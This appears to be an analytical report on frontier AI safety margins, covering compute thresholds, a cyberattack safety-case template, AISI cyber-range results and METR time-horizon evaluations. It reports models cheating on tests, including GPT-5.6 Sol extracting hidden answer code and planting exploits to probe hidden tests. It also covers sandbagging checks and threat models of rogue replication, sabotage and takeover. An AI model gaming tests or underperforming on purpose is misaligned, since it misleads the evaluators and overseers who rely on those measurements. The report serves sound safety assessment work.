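A developer can calculate training computation in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, as in the 58-day example, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Computation is also harder to understate than capability. A company that wants to avoid the extra duties can test its model half-heartedly and report a low score, but poor testing does not change how many operations the chips performed. The company could still avoid the duties by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, though its model would be somewhat weaker. A threshold is also easy to apply, because a small developer can tell that it is below the line without running any dangerous-capability tests.

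One objection is that the threshold will cover too many models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the Code. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They said the 10^25 figure may have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that there would be hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities.

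Others worry that the threshold will miss dangerous models. Any fixed limit becomes less cautious each year as training methods improve (see the GPT-2 section). A model can also use more computation after training, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that this inference-time computation, together with further training of finished models, has significantly improved models' ability to solve complex problems. Distillation, Orca's method of learning from larger models, also makes a small model's training computation a poorer guide to its ability, because much of the computation behind that ability was used to train the larger model.

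Raising the threshold would capture fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. The second error is more serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold may receive no scrutiny until its provider or the Commission recognises the danger. The provider of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork, which a good rebuttal or comparison can reduce. This favours keeping the threshold low and making classification easier to contest. 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable rule for deciding who must produce evidence, but falling below it is poor evidence of safety. Once a model is classified, the Code partly compensates for this by requiring the provider to update its report if extra inference-time computation materially changes what the model can do.

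California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical European model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would reach a fifth of the compute threshold. That threshold is part of a definition, not a presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds it cannot avoid the law by arguing that the model is harmless.

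In a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by its capabilities, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". The boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has. This definition will not go out of date, but a developer could not use it to find out whether a legal duty applied. They recommend that capability thresholds be in place before deployment for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

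### Developers' own frameworks, and enforcement so far

Both laws rely heavily on documents that developers write themselves. A signatory to the European Code defines its own risk tiers in a safety framework, its general policy for managing severe risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

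The most important result for a safety margin is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. This was often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes it impossible to calculate how far a model is from the threshold. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. The study graded written commitments as they stood in 2025, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score implies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

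The European duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company may currently be relying on a reference model whose own compliance is not yet due. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of its powers in the two months since it gained them. Much of what providers submit is confidential, so the public may not see the first disputes over a rebuttal or a safety margin. But the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to have systemic risk, and the first visible sign of a successful rebuttal might be that a model above 10^25 FLOP is missing from an up-to-date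 list.

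## The cyberattack template: an inability argument written out in full

The European Code requires providers to justify their safety margin but leaves them to work out what a full justification looks like. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. It uses a hypothetical AI system, and a developer would fill in its own model and test results. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They chose cyberattacks because researchers understood the near-term risk comparatively well, and inability because it is the simplest kind of argument.

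The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, and an argument links a claim to the claims beneath it. Claims near the top are broad, such as "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers". Claims at the bottom are narrow enough to check, for example that the system scored no higher than a junior professional on a particular set of tasks. Evidence, such as a test result or an expert's opinion, supports these narrow claims.

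Most of the template's arguments either split a claim into parts or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test. Splitting works only if the parts cover the whole claim, and replacing works only if the test resembles the real situation. Goemans and colleagues include these conditions in the diagram as separate claims so that a reviewer can challenge them. They also include defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. One defeater is that a company eager to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

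### From the top claim to a test

The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues uses a figure of one in ten million per year, but Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable". They think that nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to such a number, and that giving one would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist. They accept that two reviewers may therefore interpret the word differently. A complete safety case would have separate branches for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the template develops only the cyberattack branch.

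That branch splits into conventional attacks, which use techniques experts already understand and observe, and novel attacks, which would use unknown methods. A developer can list the important conventional attacks and test for them. It can't test for novel ones, so it instead supplies evidence that it monitors for them, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters to this argument: the harm might come faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product from the market.

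For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the template's main example, the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Technical non-experts are the second-lowest of seven tiers of attacker, which run from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to a higher tier, so the claim to test is that the system cannot make the data analyst as effective as an apprentice.

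The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person or a model searches a target system for a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade, because the participant either finds the string or doesn't. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass marks, the evaluators need to know how people in each tier perform without the model, using only an internet search. Experiments would be the best way to measure this, although volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. If there are no experiments, experts estimate the scores.

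The evaluators can then let the model work alone or with a person who gives hints, or they can watch novices use it through a chat window. The tests with novices measure most directly how far the model lowers the skill an attack requires. But an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model that does better than a person chatting with it, so the automated tests are needed too.

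At the lowest level of the template, the developer has to rule out sandbagging (discussed in a later section) and weak elicitation. The elicitation effort required depends on the attacker. A few sensible prompts may be enough for a risk model about novices, while a risk model about states requires the best tools and fine-tuning available. In the most demanding case, evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training on a practice set until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further work yields little improvement. Independent reviewers then read the records of individual runs.

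Even this leaves two defeaters. Someone outside may have better tools and keep them private, and a state may have data that the evaluators lack, such as a secret collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues answer both by setting the pass marks conservatively, so that an unexpected improvement after release does not immediately make the model dangerous. The template's only other margin of safety comes from choosing the easiest risk models for testing.

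### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the developer uses 40 challenges, 20 on finding weaknesses and 20 on exploiting them, and each participant attempts each challenge once. All the scores below are invented.

| Participant | Finding (of 20) | Exploiting (of 20) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert alone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Technical non-expert with the model | 4 | 7 | 11 |
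| Apprentice alone | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The non-expert with the model solves 11 challenges, 7 fewer than the apprentice. To be conservative, the developer sets the limit at 14 instead of the apprentice's 18, and the model stays below it. If private tools later add 4 challenges, the total rises to 15, which is still below the apprentice's level. A different model that scored 16 would exceed the limit of 14 before release. Under a limit of 18 it would have been accepted, and the same improvement would then have taken it to 20.

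On exploitation alone, the non-expert with the model already beats the apprentice by 7 to 6, which the totals don't show. This matters because an attacker who learns of a weakness from somebody else needs help only with exploiting it. The template's separate mark for each set of challenges would reveal this result, and the template lists misleading totals among its defeaters.

Forty challenges is also a small sample. A score of 11 out of 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 43%, or 17 challenges out of 40. That is well over the pass mark of 14 and almost equal to the apprentice's score. With 400 challenges and the same proportions, the upper limit would fall to about 32%, below the 35% pass mark.

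The rise from 6 to 11 is not uplift under the template's definition, because the non-expert has not reached the next tier. But if thousands of people used the model, nearly doubling what each can do might cause more harm than turning one of them into an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover larger or more frequent attacks, and they recommend research on this gap.

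They also acknowledge that the template treats every claim as either true or false. A long argument can be weak even when no single step is obviously weak, because small doubts about each claim add up. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer should be only about 60% confident that all ten hold.

### Does failing the easiest scenario rule out the harder ones?

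Goemans and colleagues reason that if a system can't enable even the most basic harmful scenarios, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. This gives the developer extra margin, since the easiest scenario is presumably some way short of a catastrophe. The reasoning is sound if every harder scenario requires all the skills of the easiest one and more. That is roughly true of people, who usually learn the basics of a profession before the advanced parts.

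It is less true of AI models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model might therefore fail the beginner's scenario because of an odd gap in its abilities and still be able to complete a harder one.

AISI had met a related problem a month earlier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the part of the exercise that involved ordinary office computing, so the result was only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. By May, a newer version had completed the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

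The user's skill also matters. A data analyst may get little help from a model because they don't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A professional with five years' experience can do both, and may need help with only one difficult step. Tests with novices would not measure how much the model helps the professional.

Still, models have generally mastered easier tasks before harder ones. AISI wrote in April 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. The inference is therefore reasonable for a model that fails nearly everything, but poor for one with mixed results. Goemans and colleagues ask for tests of "at least" the easiest scenarios, and a developer with mixed results should go beyond that minimum and test some scenarios involving skilled attackers.

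### What happened to the claim by late 2026

When the template appeared, the claim that a leading model could not turn a novice into an apprentice was at least plausible. AISI's measurements since then show how quickly that changed. AISI estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks, here at an 80% success rate rather than 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

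Progress after Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the size of the surprise. AISI put the time horizon of that model, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours, 30 times as long, takes about five doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the first estimated rate and almost two at the second. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six AISI tasks of 8 hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, AISI had timed few people on them, and Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its day at cyber tasks. But these weaknesses could hardly account for the difference between three years and eight months.

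The trend describes successive models, so it shows how soon a developer may lose the inability argument for its next model, not how much one model improves after release. A company that scheduled its reviews around a doubling time of 8 months would have done them far too late.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The table also includes results on a harder range, Zero Energy, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

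| Reported | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

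No model had solved The Last Ones before April. The later rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 runs between two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally able and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. AISI nevertheless warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, so a safety case should specify exactly which version the developer tested.

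The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways, because it has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately build a route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% in that setting, at 95% confidence.

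The setting favoured the models. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the range had automated protection but nobody watching or responding, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. According to *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

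AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the correct way to test an inability argument. News reports listed this as a caveat, which is fair when judging what members of the public can do with these models today. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the template's technical non-expert, with $1,000 to spend, could have paid for five such runs.

OpenAI's own ratings changed over the same period. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels that call for extra safeguards, "High" and "Critical". In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, just under seven months after the first High rating, it confirmed Critical in *Path to Astra*.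 Because the burden of proof was on OpenAI, the inability argument had already failed in August. AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare.

A catastrophe may not follow even when a developer can no longer make the inability argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that causing mass damage is much harder than solving a simulated network, or that the released model's safeguards worked. It can't restore the inability argument, because the developer would now be relying on defenders and safeguards.

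### Which models can still use the argument

The template's conclusion can no longer be drawn for the leading closed models. AISI sorts its shorter tasks into nearly the same tiers as the template, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which are two tiers above apprentice. These tests measured the model working alone, but a data analyst who can start such an agent can use its abilities.

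For open-weight models, the answer depends on how far they trail the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The most capable open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June and performed about as well on the shorter tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so a developer would struggle to argue that GLM-5.2 can't raise a novice by one tier. The argument is harder still because AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight ones.

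In July, a developer might have defended the weaker claim that GLM-5.2 could not complete a long attack alone. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. But the first completion came in April, and a lag of 4 to 7 months suggests that an open-weight model will have the same ability between August and November 2026. The same lag suggests that one will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027.

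These dates are rough. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of spring 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block work on attacks. The gap may have widened since the July estimate, but the best open-weight model had also improved.

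That leaves models well behind both groups. The conclusion is still defensible for models comparable to the best of early 2024, which could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and for small or specialised models that score no better after fine-tuning. Models between that level and GLM-5.2 need a proper comparison with human scores. AISI's tiers describe how hard a task is for people but don't supply the measured apprentice score the template requires.

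An open-weight release also weakens the template's argument about novel attacks, because the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor private copies. The developer would have to show by testing alone that the model is too weak to contribute to a new kind of attack, which is feasible only if the model is weak at almost everything.

### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues criticise the template's treatment of novel attacks for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence establishes the claim. The omission matters because monitoring and emergency plans are evidence that a developer would notice a new kind of attack and react to it, which doesn't establish that the model could not help with one.

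The missing argument would have to be that the response will come before serious harm does. Once somebody writes that down, a reviewer can compare the speed of the response with the speed of the attack. The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that needs a day to confirm a report and withdraw a model would be too late to stop an attack at that speed. The December result also weakens the template's assumption, reasonable in 2024, that novel attacks were speculative. The Astra models built their own tools and found routes that the designers had not planned, though AISI did not claim that the models had invented a new form of attack.

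Feakins and colleagues also want hazard analysis to begin before training. In safety engineering, a developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces its likelihood or severity, and finally records the remaining risk and names someone responsible for accepting it. This approach would add a branch to the template on what the developer did during training to limit the model's skill at attacks. The branch would probably be short, because finding faults in software is part of programming well, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

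Recording the remaining risk would be more useful. In the invented example, the model lets a non-expert solve five more challenges than before. The template leaves this increase out because the total is below the pass mark. The engineers' method would list it in the safety case as an accepted risk with a named owner. British safety regulation also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that met the pass mark would still have to take any cheap precaution.

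Feakins and colleagues wrote their own example about biological and similar weapons and about models that deceive their developers. It has controls for each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. A cyberattack version with the same structure would include filters and limits on access, so it would no longer be a pure inability argument. This mixed kind of case is the only one that can still be made for GPT-6 Astra. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not make even that case, because users could remove the safeguards.

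## GPT-5 and its successors: a margin measured in task length

The cyberattack template compares a model with people of different skill, but nobody can say how many months of progress separate a data analyst from an apprentice. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead measures ability in hours of human work. In August 2025 it used this measure to argue that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, was too weak to follow the main routes to catastrophe that METR worries about. METR also tracks how fast models improve on this measure, which gives a rough date by which such an argument will stop working. The method requires tests hard enough to find a model's limit, and by May 2026 METR's tests were no longer hard enough.

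### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly problems in software engineering and AI research, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228. METR typically times about four professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded. Each AI model attempts the same tasks alone, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

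METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's general ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula does not include the time the AI takes. The 50% time horizon, given earlier for GPT-2, is the task length at which p is 0.5, where log₂ t equals α / β. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

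GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.57. It predicts success on 16% of 20-hour tasks and 10% of 40-hour tasks, so a model with a horizon under three hours can still sometimes finish a week's work. These predictions are extrapolations, because almost all the tasks used to fit the curve are shorter. METR tried the model, using an early version for some attempts, on two tasks that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours: a text adventure game and a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. The model failed all ten attempts. A model with a 16% success rate would fail ten out of ten about 17% of the time, so this result doesn't contradict the curve.

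A 10% success rate would be alarming for a harm that someone can attempt easily and often. The 50% point is a reasonable measure only for harms that require reliable work over a long period, as METR argued its main threat models do.

### What a dangerous model would have to do

METR's assessment of GPT-5 covered AI R&D automation, rogue replication, and sabotage of the developer's own work. AI R&D automation means that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off very rapid progress. Rogue replication means that an AI system acquires the resources it needs to operate independently of people and prevents anyone from shutting those resources down. METR considers these two threats precursors to an AI takeover, and thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low if models can do neither.

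A tenfold speed-up requires nearly complete automation. If reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes a researcher 10% of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up cannot exceed ten, even if the AI works instantly. METR expects review to take longer than that in at least some areas. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, so researchers would have had to check most of what it wrote. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also describes a randomised trial in which benchmark results did not translate into speed. The best models of the time already had 50% horizons of about an hour, but experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

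Rogue replication has to succeed against opposition, since the police and banks' fraud teams would be trying to stop it. METR expects this to need much more reliability at much more complex work than the models had. It points out that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. (Direct tests of self-replication come up later, with isolated systems.)

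Task length is a less suitable measure for sabotage, because planting a subtle fault in a program might take only a few minutes. METR left general sabotage out of its November 2025 report, saying that it was hard to decide which kinds to cover and that a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. The reported margin therefore covered only AI R&D automation and rogue replication, and METR acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either.

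In August METR concluded that further development of models like GPT-5 was very unlikely to reach either precursor, as long as the improvement was no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. METR later noted a problem with this condition: it depends on how much the next model improves, which a developer can't know in advance. The November report uses a fixed period of six months instead, so G, the allowance for growth, can be calculated.

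The capability threshold, T, is less definite. METR wrote in November that a time horizon of 20 hours was "still below what we consider necessary" for a catastrophe by either route, but it did not give the length at which it would start to worry. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have to double 3.1 times to reach 20 hours, so GPT-5 was at least 3.1 doublings short of the danger level.

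### Checking that the score was not too low

METR had to rule out that GPT-5 was much more capable than its score suggested. It had another AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts an outside tester cannot observe.

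The November report summarises OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had told METR of any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements but assumed they were true for its assessment.

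That weakens an inability argument, because OpenAI had an interest in the conclusion and the allowance for poor elicitation, E, depended partly on OpenAI's own assurances. OpenAI also had the right to approve the text, though METR understood that it would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. Lucas Sato, replying to readers of the GPT-5 report on the forum LessWrong, wrote that METR had redacted details of the checklist but that no redaction affected the conclusions, although a regulator can still make little use of an assurance that outsiders can't read.

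METR tested some of the other assumptions itself. It found that OpenAI's own agent software did worse than METR's, with an estimated horizon below an hour, and that letting the model generate more text made only a modest difference beyond a certain point. It also checked 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. An automated monitor flagged seven of the records, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR described its evidence on sandbagging as weak and thought the model could easily tell when it was being tested.

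METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated, and it suspected that seven tasks were faulty. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also dropping the suspect tasks raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, almost double the reported figure. METR called even this figure "far from concerning."

### Six months ahead

METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become by April 2026. It repeatedly resampled its data and, for each sample, estimated the model's current horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's horizons had grown. It projected each estimate forward, starting 60 days before the model's release in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR took as its worst case. METR thought that most other reasonable methods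 would also give a figure below 20 hours.

The known margin, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours, was 2.9 doublings. METR's worst case used up 2.3 of them, which left 0.6. If horizons double every four months, that remainder lasts a little over two months.

If we start from a less favourable 5 hours 15 minutes and allow for six months of development plus two months of possible internal use, four-month doublings bring the horizon to 21 hours, which leaves no margin below 20 hours. That doesn't refute METR's conclusion, because METR judged 20 hours to be comfortably below the danger level. But the conclusion then depended less on the test results than on that judgement. METR supported it with examples, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, and with its experience that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks.

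For this projection, METR assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

### The margin converted into months

If horizons grow at a steady rate, the length of time the margin will last is

log₂(T / C) × d,

where C is the current horizon and d is the doubling time. In January 2026 METR re-measured GPT-5 with an enlarged set of tasks and put its horizon at 214 minutes. For T, the calculation below uses both the 20 hours METR considered safe and an illustrative 40 hours, one working week. A researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called a 40-hour horizon an important benchmark, but it is not a threshold that METR has adopted here.

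Going from 214 minutes to 20 hours takes about 2.5 doublings, and going to 40 hours takes about 3.5. METR's original work found a doubling time of about 7 months over the long run and 4 months more recently. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

| Doubling time | Months to 20 hours | Months to 40 hours | 40 hours reached, counting from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
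| 7 months | 17 | 24 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | 10 | 14 | October 2026 |
| 89 days | 7 | 10 | June 2026 |

The choice of doubling time matters more than the choice between 20 and 40 hours, which adds one doubling. At the two faster rates, the margin to 40 hours had run out by autumn 2026. The rate can also change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

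Errors in the measured horizon also change the estimated margin in months. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes between August and January, although the model had not changed. That is 0.64 of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, the better measurement alone removed about two and a half months of margin. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting for uncertain task times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

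The same analysis found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of growth. If METR had set T by timing people on 20-hour tasks in the same way, much of this error would cancel out, because T and C would be wrong by a similar factor. But it had very few tasks that long, and its 20-hour examples are partly hypothetical projects whose length METR estimated.

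Doublings may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although it rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5 was already past the easy stretch, so a doubling time estimated partly from older models that were passing through it might make the remaining margin look shorter than it was. However, growth after GPT-5 doesn't suggest that the margin was much longer than it looked.

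### When the tasks ran out

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) warned that METR's tasks might not measure horizons beyond about 8 hours. In its November progress report, METR (2025) wrote that most of the tasks used in its calculations took people 8 hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. It said it was building longer tasks.

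METR also directly estimated the ceiling on the horizons its tests could measure. It calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best of all the models tested, and got about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks it suspected were faulty. These figures are generous for any real model, because the hypothetical agent benefits from every model's lucky attempts. So in November 2025 METR was relying on 20 hours as a safe level when its tests probably couldn't measure a horizon that long. A score well below the ceiling could still support the argument, but METR could not tell from a score near it how much margin was left.

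The statistical uncertainty grew as models approached the ceiling. A METR note by one of the method's main authors, published nine months after the original paper, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A cautious developer would have compared T with the upper limit instead of the central estimate and found no demonstrated margin.

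METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". That is longer than the 13 hours 25 minutes METR had projected as the worst case for April. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's, so the forecast did not strictly fail, but the industry as a whole had reached the limit of what METR considered plausible for one company.

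"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound on capability, and an inability argument needs an upper bound. The result is compatible with a true horizon of 17 hours, which is below the level METR had called safe in November, or 60 hours, which is above the illustrative threshold.

METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The model's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

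| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest and lowest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, more than the entire margin between GPT-5 and 40 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of how to count cheating had made a difference of only half a doubling. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard practice and is fair for ranking models, but it isn't the cautious choice for a safety argument. A model that cheats on a task might still be able to solve it honestly. Finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is also a dangerous skill, and rogue replication would probably require it.

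METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Like the argument the European Code allows, this one relies on comparison with other models, and it has the same weakness, since METR had published only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

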